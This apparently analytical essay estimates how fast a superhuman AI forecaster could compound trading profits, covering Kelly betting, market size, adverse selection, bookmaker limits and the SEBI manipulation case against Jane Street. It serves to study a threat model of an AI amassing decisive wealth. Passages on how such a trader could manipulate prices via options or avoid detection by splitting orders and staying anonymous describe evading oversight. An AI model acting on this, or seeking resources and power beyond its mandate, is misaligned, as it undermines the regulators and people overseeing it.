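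Hudson River Trading made about $12.3 billion in 2025, Sen reported for Reuters. It made $11.4 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone, of which $7.4 billion was net profit (Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*).

Despite the boom, net income at the market maker Virtu fell 2.7% in that same quarter, to $284.9 million, according to *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026).

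Jane Street, JPMorgan, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading together had about $100 billion in trading revenue in 2025. If JPMorgan has about an eighth of all banks' trading revenue, which is a rough guess, then the world's banks and the three other firms took in about $350 billion. Perhaps half of that pays for services that better forecasts would not replace, such as lending to hedge funds and holding large inventories of bonds for clients. Firms also have to cover their costs out of this revenue. Jane Street paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Using a machine could avoid much of that cost but would require spending on computing.

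### The size of the pool

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| French | Cost of active investing in American shares | $102 billion in 2006; $235–470 billion at today's market value |
| Berk and van Binsbergen | Mutual funds' gains over index funds, before fees | At most $36 billion in today's money |
| LCH's list, adjusted | Hedge funds' gains beyond those of the market, before fees | $190–370 billion in 2025 |
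| Company results | Trading revenue of banks and trading firms | $100 billion for four firms in 2025; perhaps $350 billion for all banks and the three trading firms |

These amounts overlap, so their sum would be too high. French's total already includes hedge fund fees and market makers' gains in American shares. When Jane Street invests in a hedge fund, the same profit can appear in both the third and fourth rows. But the table also leaves out individuals, commodity traders and many smaller firms that trade for themselves. A reasonable range for the whole pool is $300 billion to $1 trillion a year, with $500 billion as a working figure. The total will probably be higher in 2026 than in 2025.

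The square-root law gives an independent check. If a market's value is 200 times its daily trading volume, investors trade about $350 billion of American shares a day. Suppose a forecaster finds a new 2% pricing error, as large as a typical daily price move, in every share every day and limits each order to 10% of the day's volume. By the earlier calculation, it would make about $1.6 million for every $1 billion of volume, or $140 billion a year, before the cost of selling. Trading foreign shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives could multiply this profit several times, but the estimate already assumes an extraordinary forecasting edge.

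### What a tenth or a half of the pool would buy

A tenth of a $500 billion pool is $50 billion a year. That is less than Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing that November, which would take 18 years to cover at $50 billion a year. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a tenth of the pool is less than 1% of its spending. Jane Street already takes around 7% of the pool, which has made its owners very rich but hasn't given them anything like the power of a state.

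Half of the pool, $250 billion a year, could give one AI developer a large lead in computing power. It is nearly four times Anthropic's revenue and would cover the company's commitments in less than four years. But it is less than 4% of US government spending, and to get it the forecaster would have to displace many of the world's largest banks and hedge funds. If the pool is $1 trillion, half of it would be about 7% of US government spending.

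### Whether the pool is fixed

French's estimate of the pool grew more than 14-fold in dollars over 26 years because the market grew. As a share of the market's value, it was between 0.61% and 0.74% in 24 of the 27 years. Trading costs fell from 0.55% of the market's value to 0.21%, even though investors traded much more, but higher spending on mutual funds and hedge funds offset most of the savings. Cheaper trading can therefore attract much more activity without increasing the pool's share of the market's value.

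Sharpe's arithmetic also assumes that the market portfolio never changes, as Pedersen points out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018). In reality, companies issue and buy back shares, and indexes add and drop companies, so even passive investors have to trade. Active managers can profit from those trades and so, as a group, can beat the market.

French's evidence suggests that index investors lose little in this way. Before expenses, Vanguard's fund for the whole American market trailed the market by only 0.04% a year from 1992 to 2006, and the cash it held more than explained the gap. However, the margin of error was around 0.18% a year, or $18 billion for every $10 trillion in index funds. The comparison also misses losses that the fund and its benchmark share, such as when a new company joins both at an inflated price that later falls.

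New counterparties keep arriving despite several years of record profits for trading firms. The brokerage Robinhood, which mainly serves individuals, had record revenue of $1.31 billion in the second quarter of 2026, helped by a surge in betting on prediction markets (Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood CFO details surging prediction market business as firm posts record revenue*). Trading in American share options grew 14.3% in the third quarter, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *US options volumes rise 14% as Nasdaq market share slips in Q3*. However, neither figure shows that a better forecaster would attract such people.

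Over a longer period, many individuals did move from owning shares directly to investing through funds. Their direct holdings fell from 47.9% of American shares in 1980 to 21.5% in 2007. French concluded that if professionals had been profiting from amateurs' mistakes, more professionals were now competing for fewer mistakes. Large hedge funds' practice of returning profits to investors also suggests that good opportunities are limited. Citadel, which shares a founder with Citadel Securities, plans to return about $3.5 billion for 2026, on top of roughly $33 billion since 2017, according to *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026).

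How far the pool could grow depends on how much people will lose before they stop trading. French thinks many active investors don't know they are losing on average, are overconfident, or enjoy the prestige of having money in a successful fund. A loss of 0.67% a year is hard to notice when share prices often move by more than that in a day. Investors might not notice twice that amount either, so a superhuman forecaster could plausibly double the pool. A tenfold increase is much less plausible, because it would cost shareholders 6.7% a year, the entire return after inflation that French assumed for American shares. Those who trade most would lose even more, and they could avoid most of the loss by buying an index fund.

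## How fast capital can compound from a forecasting edge

A trader who starts with $1 million is far too small to be limited by the size of the pool. How fast their capital grows depends on how much of it they can safely stake on each forecast.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a trader can make repeated bets that each win $1 for every $1 staked, with a probability p of winning that is above one half. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth. If p is 0.55, ten such bets multiply expected wealth by 2.6, but the trader has only a 1 in 395 chance of winning all ten and otherwise goes broke.

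Suppose the trader always stakes a fraction f of their capital instead. Each win multiplies capital by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the share of wins settles near p, so the logarithm of capital grows on each bet by an average of:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where the derivative is zero:

p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

f = 2p − 1

This is the Kelly fraction. Putting it back into the first formula gives the highest possible growth per bet:

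ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.55, the trader should stake 10% of their capital on each bet, and their capital then grows by about 0.5% per bet. It doubles after about 138 bets, and turning $1 million into $10 billion takes about 1,840.

For even-money bets, the Kelly fraction equals the edge, and capital grows per bet by roughly half the square of the edge, so doubling the edge quadruples the growth rate. At p = 0.6, the edge is 0.2 and growth is about 2% per bet. A trader would need only one such bet each trading day to reach the forum commenter's 2% a day.

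A trader could also reach 2% a day with about 100 independent bets, each with a 51% chance of winning and each risking 2% of the trader's capital. This would require a lot of borrowing. If a typical position gains or loses 2% of its value, each position must be as large as the trader's entire capital, and 100 positions held at once would total 100 times that capital.

### Growth as information received

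*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) shows that the fastest possible growth rate of a gambler's capital equals the rate at which they receive information about the outcomes. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, each message carries one bit of information, and the gambler can stake everything and double their money every time. If it is right only 55% of the time, each message carries 0.0072 bits, and the gambler's capital takes about 138 bets to double at best.

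Kelly extended this to odds that imply the wrong probabilities, which is closer to the position of a trader facing a mispriced share. If the price implies a probability π and the correct one is p, the highest growth is:

p ln(p / π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − π))

The drug company's $10 share price implied a one-in-three chance of success, and the forecaster correctly put it at 60%. The formula gives growth of 0.148, so over a long series of such trades, capital would typically multiply by 1.16 per trade. This requires the forecaster to put 80% of their capital into the shares, which multiplies their capital by 1.8 if the trial succeeds and by 0.6 if it fails. A 40% edge therefore increases capital by only 16% per trade, because the forecaster has to survive the failures. If the price is right, p equals π and growth is zero.

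### Growth from a Sharpe ratio

Share prices move by many different amounts, so a trader needs a version of the rule that isn't limited to two outcomes. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, derives one by dividing time into ever smaller steps. Edward Thorp invented card counting in blackjack and later managed a hedge fund. If a strategy earns m a year with volatility s, the risk-free rate is r, and the trader's positions are f times their capital, growth is:

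g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s² / 2

The last term is the cost of volatility, since uneven returns compound more slowly than steady ones, and it rises with the square of the stake. Growth is highest when:

f = (m − r) / s²

g = r + (Sharpe ratio)² / 2

The table leaves out interest and assumes that large trades cost nothing to execute. The last column is for a strategy whose own volatility is 10% a year.

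| Sharpe ratio | Growth in one year | Time from $1 million to $10 billion | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65-fold | 18.4 years | 10 times capital |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 4.6 years | 20 times capital |
| 3 | 90-fold | 2.0 years | 30 times capital |

In theory, a Sharpe ratio of 3 is therefore enough for the kind of growth assumed in the AI argument. Medallion had a ratio of about 2 but grew by 63% a year, far below the 639% in the table for that ratio.

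### Why traders stake less than the formula allows

In the continuous formula, doubling the Kelly stake removes all growth above the risk-free rate, and the same is nearly true of the bet with a 55% chance of winning. After 55 wins and 45 losses, a trader who staked 10% of their capital each time has 1.65 times what they started with. One who staked 20% has slightly less than they started with, and one who staked 30% has lost 80%. Expected wealth still rises with the stake, but only because a few very lucky traders would become extremely rich.

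Thorp shows that even a trader who uses the correct Kelly stake has a 50% chance of losing half their starting capital at some point. Staking half as much reduces this chance to 12.5% and keeps three quarters of the growth. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, reaching $10 billion would then take 6.1 years instead of 4.6.

Uncertainty about the edge is another reason to stake less. If the true edge is half of what the trader thinks, a stake meant to be full Kelly is actually double Kelly and produces no growth. Thorp argues that traders are more likely to overestimate their edge than underestimate it, since a strategy may look good because of data mining, and one that works attracts competitors. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) describes staking a fraction of the Kelly amount as a widely used defence against this. A forecaster that makes thousands of independent bets a day could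 measure its edge quickly, so it would need a smaller safety margin than a person who makes ten trades a year, though it would still have to notice when the edge shrank.

Limits on borrowing also restrict the stake. Thorp notes that American rules let a broker's ordinary customers hold shares worth at most twice their capital when they buy. For the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and volatility of 10%, this limit reduces growth from 7.4-fold to 1.46-fold a year, and reaching $10 billion takes 24 years. Hedge funds can borrow more, but interest reduces the best amount to borrow. By Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500, the best leverage is 2.2 for an investor who can borrow at the Treasury bill rate of 6%, and 1.3 for one who pays 8%. The formula also assumes that prices never jump. On one day in October 1987 the index fell 23%, enough to wipe out anyone whose holdings in it were more than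 4.3 times their capital.

Thorp's results suggest how much these limits matter. Over 28.5 years his funds made about 20% a year with volatility of 6%. If Treasury bills paid 6%, that is a Sharpe ratio of 2.3, and under the formula, capital could grow 15-fold each year. His investors' money instead took nearly four years to double, even though Thorp knew the formula better than almost anyone and had a strong incentive to use it.

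### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that not everyone wants their capital to grow as fast as possible. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he granted that a Kelly bettor will eventually, "with odds that go to one", beat an investor who bets to suit their own taste for risk. But he argued that a high chance of finishing ahead does not make up for the bad outcomes if the investor dislikes those outcomes enough.

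Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, works through an example from Samuelson's letters. A stock either quadruples or loses three quarters of its value, with equal chances, and cash earns nothing. The Kelly bettor keeps half their money in the stock, which typically grows their wealth by 25% per period. Harriet, a more cautious investor, holds 2/9 in the stock and typically grows her wealth by 18%. Tom, an investor who cares less about losses, puts in everything. His expected wealth more than doubles each period, but his typical wealth doesn't grow. If these choices reflect what Harriet and Tom want, neither would be better off switching to the Kelly stake, however long they play.

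Ziemba, who has used Kelly stakes in his own trading, agrees. In his simulation, a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. Over 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was $17,269 with Kelly stakes and $8,043 with half-Kelly stakes. But 13% of the Kelly bettors made no profit, and the unluckiest finished with $18.

The usual reply, which Ziemba quotes from Harry Markowitz, is that the Kelly rule is the best one in the long run for an investor who cares about the rate of growth achieved instead of final wealth. The rule also gives the shortest expected time to reach a distant target. The AI argument is about how soon a forecaster could become decisively rich, so the Kelly rate is a good benchmark for it even if few people would choose to bet that way.

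One exception is a trader who doesn't mind going broke. By staking everything on each of 14 bets with a 55% chance of winning, they could turn $1 million into more than $10 billion, with about a 1 in 4,300 chance of success. Kelly conceded that in a game of fixed length, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being rich or broke.

### The crystal-ball experiment

In November 2023, Victor Haghani and James White of the investment firm Elm Wealth tested how well people size their bets when they have advance knowledge. The writer Nassim Taleb had conjectured that an investor who received the news a day early would go bust in less than a year. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the experiment, in which 118 young adults with financial training each received $50 and saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year from 2008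 to 2022, with market prices blacked out. For each page, they could buy or short the S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bonds at prices from before the market had reacted to the news, with up to 50 times leverage. They kept their final balance, up to $100.

The average player gained 3.2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust. Players predicted the market's direction correctly on only 51.5% of their trades, and they did not bet more when they were more likely to be right. On about 30% of the days they traded, their positions exceeded 20 times their capital. For a player who expected to be right 55% of the time, the Kelly stakes would have been about six times capital for shares and eight times for bonds.

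Five senior traders from banks and hedge funds also played, and all of them made money. The average gain was 130% and the median 60%. They were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on the rest.

Elm Wealth's own figures cast doubt on its claim that better sizing explains most of the difference. If the students had made the same predictions with the Kelly stakes above, none would have gone bust, but their average gain would have been only 10%. The traders' better predictions, and their sense of which ones to trust, must account for much of the other 120 percentage points. Five people are also a small sample, and students may gamble more freely with a gift of $50 than with their savings.

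Someone who makes one even-money bet a day has to be right 60% of the time to grow their capital by 2% a day. The expert traders were right about as often, 63% of the time, when they could see the next day's front page.

AI models later played the same game, with a starting balance of $1 million in play money. According to Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 67.9% of its trades and finished with an average of $3.3 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 55.3% and lost 47% of its money, although its average daily return was 8.3%. Its daily Sharpe ratio was 0.16, so a Kelly stake would have had daily volatility of 16%, but its volatility was 53%. Volatility reduces compound growth by about half its square, which is 14% here, so the 8.3% average gain became a typical loss of about 6% a day.

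The models may have drawn on training data about some of these days, although Elm Wealth told them not to use market data. This casts doubt on their accuracy but not on the finding that they bet too much. The overbetting was easy to correct. When Elm Wealth had Gemini read a book on investment sizing before playing, the model cut its stakes by about four fifths and made 30%.

### From exponential to linear growth

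The growth rates so far assume that the trader can keep increasing their stakes, which stopped being true for one of Ziemba's strategies. Small companies' shares tended to beat large ones around the turn of the year, and he traded on this with futures for 14 years from 1982, making money every time. He stopped when his orders reached 7% of the trading volume in one of the futures he needed, because that volume was shrinking and he worried about being unable to sell. He had also taught the trade to a much richer group at Morgan Stanley.

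*Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of a strategy for gold futures, adds price impact to the growth formula. With leverage L, growth above the risk-free rate has the form:

(m − r)L − s²L² / 2 − cL^1.5

Under the square-root law, c rises with the square root of the trader's capital, so when a trader becomes 100 times richer, c grows tenfold and the best leverage falls. The gold strategy could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars before costs exceeded its edge. *Optimal growth trajectories with finite carrying capacity* (2015) solves a similar problem and finds that the trader must keep adjusting the stake as capital approaches the limit.

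Suppose a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 starts with $1 million and uses full Kelly stakes, but cannot increase the positions once capital reaches $1 billion. The average return is 400% a year, but while the trader is reinvesting, volatility reduces the compound growth rate to half of this. After capital reaches $1 billion, the positions stay the same size and gains add up without compounding, so the trader makes an average of $4 billion a year.

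| Wealth | Time with no limit | Time if positions stop growing at $1 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| $10 billion | 4.6 years | 5.7 years |
| $100 billion | 5.8 years | 28 years |
| $1 trillion | 6.9 years | 253 years |

The best way to bet also changes when winnings can't be reinvested. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and noted that he should maximize his expected gain. People seem to make this adjustment without knowing the theory. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found that participants were cautious in roughly the way the Kelly rule recommends when gains compounded, and close to indifferent to risk when gains only added up. A trader who has reached capacity, as Medallion did at about $10 billion, no longer needs to bet cautiously for the sake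 of growth.

A forecaster far above human level would have a higher limit because it would have a better edge and many more strategies. Suppose it has a Sharpe ratio of 3 and can capture a tenth of the $500 billion annual pool. Starting from $1 million with full Kelly stakes, it would be making $50 billion a year after 1.9 years, but would then need another 20 years to accumulate $1 trillion. Starting with $1 billion from an AI company would cut the 1.9 years to less than five months but barely change the 20 years that follow.

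## How market makers, bookmakers and regulators respond to winners

Capital can compound at these rates only if other people keep accepting the forecaster's trades. Market makers and bookmakers lose money to better-informed customers, a problem called adverse selection, and have several ways to protect themselves.

### The spread as a defence

Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) shows how a market maker can break even without knowing which customers are informed. The market maker quotes a bid, at which it will buy one share, and a higher ask, at which it will sell one. Customers then arrive one at a time. Unlike the market maker in Kyle's model, it has to set its prices before it sees the order. The informed customers don't need inside information and may just be better at interpreting public information, so the model also covers a superhuman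 forecaster.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $0 or $100, with equal chances, and 10% of customers know which. The other 90% are noise traders, half of whom buy and half of whom sell. If the share is worth $100, all the informed customers buy, so the next customer has a 55% chance of being a buyer. If it is worth $0, the chance is 45%. When a customer does buy, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the share is worth $100:

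(0.5 × 0.55) ÷ (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.55

The market maker therefore has to charge $55 to break even, and the same reasoning gives a bid of $45. It loses $45 to each informed trader and gains $5 on average from each noise trader, so the gains from nine noise traders offset the loss to one informed trader.

The market maker also learns from every trade. After one customer buys, it puts the chance that the value is $100 at 55%, and its next quotes are a bid of $50 and an ask of $59.90. Glosten and Milgrom's formula implies that it needs about 230 trades on average to become 99% sure of the value. If 20% of customers were informed, the first spread would be twice as wide, but the market maker would need only about 57 trades.

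These noise traders accept any price. Suppose instead that each has a personal limit between $0 and $100 and refuses to trade at a worse price. A wider spread then drives some of them away, which leaves a larger share of informed customers and forces the market maker to widen the spread again.

| Share of customers who are informed | Bid and ask if noise traders accept any price | Bid and ask if noise traders have limits |
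|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 and $55 | $44.44 and $55.56 |
| 30% | $35 and $65 | $28.57 and $71.43 |
| 40% | $30 and $70 | $16.67 and $83.33 |
| 50% | $25 and $75 | No trade |

When 50% of customers are informed, the market maker can break even only by quoting $0 and $100, and nobody gains by trading at those prices. The market then stays closed until the informed customers leave or their knowledge becomes public in some other way. A forecaster that trades heavily raises the informed share in every market it enters, so it could damage the markets it depends on.

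The simplified model in *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) likewise assumes a known share of informed traders. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) expresses doubt that a real market maker would know this share. The survey also notes that spreads narrow much more slowly in practice than the model predicts.

### How firms sort their customers

A dealer that knows who its customers are can treat each one differently, usually based on how prices move after that customer's trades. If a dealer sells a share for $50.02 and the market price a minute later is $50.05, the dealer has lost three cents. If this keeps happening with the same customer, the dealer can offer that customer worse prices or stop dealing with them.

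The number of trades needed to identify an informed customer is roughly:

(required t-statistic × typical price move ÷ average loss per trade)²

If the price typically moves five cents in a minute and the customer's trades cost the dealer one cent on average, the dealer needs 225 trades to reach a t-statistic of 3. A forecaster that makes thousands of trades a day with one dealer would make that many within hours. The forecaster needs similar statistics to measure its own short-term edge, so the dealer could discover the edge almost as soon as the forecaster can be sure of it. But the dealer can learn little from one-minute price moves about a customer whose predictions take months to come true.

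Trading firms such as Citadel Securities also pay American brokers such as Robinhood to send many customer orders to them instead of to an exchange. The firms want these orders because individuals usually know little that is not already in the price.

This worsens prices for everyone still trading on the exchange. In the example with 10% informed customers, suppose half of all orders come from uninformed individuals, and a trading firm buys all of those orders. The informed share of the remaining orders rises to 20%, and the exchange's quotes widen from $45 and $55 to $40 and $60. The firm can buy from these individuals at $41 and sell to them at $59, pay their broker and still make a profit. The informed forecaster has to accept the exchange's wider spread.

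In currency markets, many dealers reserve the right to refuse a trade for a fraction of a second after the customer has accepted the price. This "last look" is meant for checking that the price is still valid and the customer has enough credit, but a dealer can also use it to see which way the market moves. If a customer is good at predicting these moves, dealers may refuse the winning trades and accept the losing ones. New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million in 2015 over its use of last look.

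A market maker on an anonymous exchange can only estimate how much of the trading is informed. The best-known measure is VPIN, which David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara developed. It divides trading into batches of equal volume and averages this quantity over recent batches:

|volume started by buyers − volume started by sellers| ÷ total volume

In the Glosten–Milgrom example with 10% informed customers, a batch contains on average 55% buys and 45% sells, or the reverse, so VPIN would be about 10% if the batches were large enough for chance imbalances to average out.

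VPIN's inventors reported that it rose to unusual levels before the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that it peaked only after the crash, and that its apparent power to predict volatility came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. A pension fund that sells heavily to raise cash also creates an imbalance, even if it has no special information, so VPIN is a poor guide to whether a superior forecaster is in the market.

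### Bookmakers' limits on winning customers

Bookmakers know who their customers are and can refuse any bet. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) report in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* that they bet profitably for a few months before bookmakers began limiting their accounts.

The three researchers did not try to predict football matches better than bookmakers do. They took the average odds across as many as 32 bookmakers as their forecast and looked for a bookmaker that was out of line. Odds of 2.5 mean that a winning bet returns $2.50 for every dollar staked, so one divided by the odds is the probability they imply. In 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015, the average implied probability matched the real frequency of each result almost perfectly, after subtracting three to six percentage points for the bookmakers' margin. The researchers placed a bet when:

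best odds > 1 ÷ (1 ÷ average odds − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.5, the implied probability is 40%. Subtracting five points leaves 35%, so the rule requires odds above 2.86 from at least one bookmaker. The estimated margin for home wins was 3.4 points, which implies a true chance of 36.6% and an edge of about 4.6% at odds of 2.86.

| Test | Number of bets | Return per dollar staked |
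|---|---|---|
| Simulation with final odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds one to five hours before the match, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, no money staked, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real money, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

The real bets made $957.50, a return of 7.2% on 265 stakes of $50, so the reported 8.5% may be slightly too high.

Luck cannot plausibly explain the simulated profits. The researchers chose the five-point margin partly because it did well in the first simulation, but it also worked on the later matches. The 672 live bets are much weaker evidence, because random bets at the best available odds would have matched their combined profit about one time in 11.

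Within a few months, bookmakers were refusing or reducing the researchers' bets. Sportingbet limited one stake to $1.25, and William Hill limited another to about $24. The researchers gave up. They had won less than $1,000 in total and had no forecasting model of their own, so the bookmakers were probably reacting to how they bet. A customer who bets only when a bookmaker's odds are unusually generous is likely to cost it money eventually.

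Britain's Gambling Commission has since collected data on almost 15 million accounts and found that bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31% (SBC News, 2025). About 62% of the restricted accounts had a reduced maximum stake. Bookmakers had closed more than half, often after reducing the stakes, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*. The trade publication InGame reports that 36% of restricted accounts could stake no more than 9% of the normal amount.

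According to the law firm Wiggin, about 47% of restricted accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of the winning accounts and 3% of the losing ones. Bookmakers left most winners unrestricted, perhaps because many had won only a little and by luck. More than half of the restricted accounts had not made a profit, which is further evidence that bookmakers do not judge customers by results alone.

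Keen bettors face limits more often. In a survey of almost 10,000 bettors, 31.9% reported a restriction in the past 12 months, up from 25.6% in the 2023 survey, according to Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*. This is compatible with the Commission's 4.31% because one person can have accounts with many bookmakers, as SoloAzar notes. People who answer such a survey also probably bet more seriously than most.

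### Betting exchanges and Bill Benter

A bookmaker limits winners because it pays their winnings itself. A betting exchange such as Betfair matches customers who want to back a result with others who want to bet against it, and takes a commission. It has much less reason to exclude winners, although they can drive away the losers the exchange needs. Betfair introduced an extra charge for its most successful customers in 2008 and raised the top rate to 60% of their profits in 2011.

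Operators of horse-racing pools also tolerate winners. They pool all bets of one kind on a race, keep a fixed percentage, and divide the rest among those who picked the winner. Bill Benter, an American who had counted cards at blackjack, began betting on Hong Kong races in the 1980s. He built a statistical model of each horse's chances and combined its estimates with the public odds, which contained information his model lacked. According to Kit Chellel's 2018 article for Bloomberg, Benter made close to $1 billion over his career.

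No bookmaker could limit Benter's stakes in a pool, but his own bets reduced his payout. Suppose the public has put $1 million into a pool, including $180,000 on a horse with a 25% chance of winning, and the operator keeps 17.5%. Each dollar on that horse will return $4.58 if it wins, so a small bet has an edge of about 15%. A bet of $16,000 reduces the edge to 7% and earns an expected $1,100, which is nearly the most that anyone could make from the public's error. A bet of $33,000 earns nothing on average. Benter could become very rich because Hong Kong's pools were unusually large and he could bet on many races, but like a trader in shares, he got a worse price the more he bet.

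### India's case against Jane Street

Financial regulators investigate winning traders whom they suspect of moving prices instead of predicting them. Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium for allegedly using Jane Street's secret trading strategy, and press reports in April 2024 revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. After reading the reports, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began examining Jane Street's trades. SEBI's interim order of July 2025 appears in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

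The case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. On 17 January 2024, when some of these options expired, trading in them was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the shares. SEBI alleged that Jane Street made large trades in the shares and their futures to move the index and profit from much larger positions in options.

For example, buying the shares pushes up the index, which lowers the price of options that pay off when the index falls. A trader can buy those options, then sell the shares and profit as the index drops. The trader loses money on the shares because of price impact but can make far more on the options. SEBI also alleged a second method, which Outlook Business' *Jane Street Barred From India’s Securities Market, Here’s What It Means* describes as making large trades near the close to influence derivatives' settlement prices.

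From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street made ₹36,502 crore in India, or about $4.3 billion (a crore is 10 million). It gained ₹43,289 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures. Such results could come from manipulation or from ordinary hedging, in which losses on one position offset gains on another. SEBI, India's securities regulator, said in its order that profits alone don't indicate illegality, and it based its accusation of manipulation on the pattern of trades. It put the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore ($570 million), about 13% of the total.

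SEBI barred Jane Street from the market and told banks not to let the firm withdraw money without permission. It lifted the ban after Jane Street placed ₹4,843 crore in escrow, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

Jane Street has described its trades as ordinary arbitrage between options and shares. It told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). In October, the firm again denied before the tribunal that it had manipulated the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). SEBI replied that Jane Street already had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should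 explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

On 21 October 2026 the tribunal heard arguments about whether SEBI must hand over more trading records, and reserved its decision. It has not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

A forecaster with enough capital might want to profit from its own price impact in this way, but laws against manipulation restrict this. Even an honest forecaster could have its trades investigated if it trades both shares and options. Regulators can also reduce noise trading. In October 2024, SEBI announced measures to curb what it saw as excessive trading in index options on expiry days.

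### How much of this a skilled trader can avoid

Share traders can avoid most of what happened to Kaunitz and colleagues. Orders on an exchange are usually anonymous to other traders, so a market maker cannot single out a winner and refuse to trade. A trader can also divide orders among many brokers so that none sees the whole plan, and buy slowly enough to blend in with other trading. Medallion has made extraordinary profits for more than three decades without its counterparties shutting it out. Market makers are therefore unlikely to exclude a superhuman forecaster as bookmakers exclude good bettors.

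A forecaster can trade anonymously, but its trades still move the price, even when it splits them into smaller orders. It also doesn't get to trade against the individual investors' orders that brokers sell to trading firms. It could try to buy those orders, but it would have to compete for them with Citadel Securities and other firms.

Hiding from regulators is harder, because they can demand records that other traders never see. SEBI treated four Jane Street companies as one group, partly because they had opened trading accounts using the same internet domain. A forecaster that borrows must also reveal at least some of its positions to its lenders, who can demand more collateral or withdraw credit when those positions lose money.

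## Why correct forecasters can be ruined before prices correct

A wrong price can move further from the correct one before it corrects, and lenders who then demand more collateral can ruin a trader whose forecast is right. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how this happens even when the trade is certain to pay off eventually. Textbook arbitrage, buying an asset in one market and selling the same asset for more in another, needs no capital and has no risk, but real arbitrageurs are mostly specialists who need capital and raise it from other people. Those people cannot evaluate the trades themselves, so they judge the arbitrageurs by their results.

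### Selling when the opportunity is best

Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and everyone will know this by the end of the year. Pessimistic noise traders would value it at only $70 million. Arbitrageurs who know the true value have $20 million from investors and put all of it into the shares. In Shleifer and Vishny's model:

price of the company = true value − noise traders' pessimism + arbitrageurs' money

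The company therefore trades at $90 million, and the arbitrageurs own 22.2% of it. If they hold their shares until the end of the year, they will make 11%.

Now suppose the noise traders become more pessimistic, and would value the company at only $60 million. The arbitrageurs lose money. Their investors cannot tell whether this is bad luck or bad judgement, so they withdraw some of what remains:

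arbitrageurs' money = $20 million − a × trading loss

If a is 1, investors withdraw nothing. In their example, Shleifer and Vishny set a at 1.2, so investors withdraw 20 cents for every dollar the arbitrageurs lose. Solving the two equations gives a price of $76.4 million and leaves the arbitrageurs with $16.4 million. They now own 21.4% of the company, so they have sold shares even though the gain from holding them has risen from 11% to 31%.

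The same equations show what happens if investors are more nervous:

| Withdrawn for each dollar lost | Price of the company | Share the arbitrageurs own | Gain from holding to the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $77.1 million | 22.2% | 30% |
| $0.20 | $76.4 million | 21.4% | 31% |
| $1 | $72 million | 16.7% | 39% |
| $2 | $60 million | 0% | 67% |

In the last row the arbitrageurs have to sell everything, although they were right about the company's value.

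Arbitrageurs can protect themselves by keeping some cash. In the $0.20 example, this is worthwhile if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest only $17.4 million at first and can buy more shares instead of selling when the price falls.

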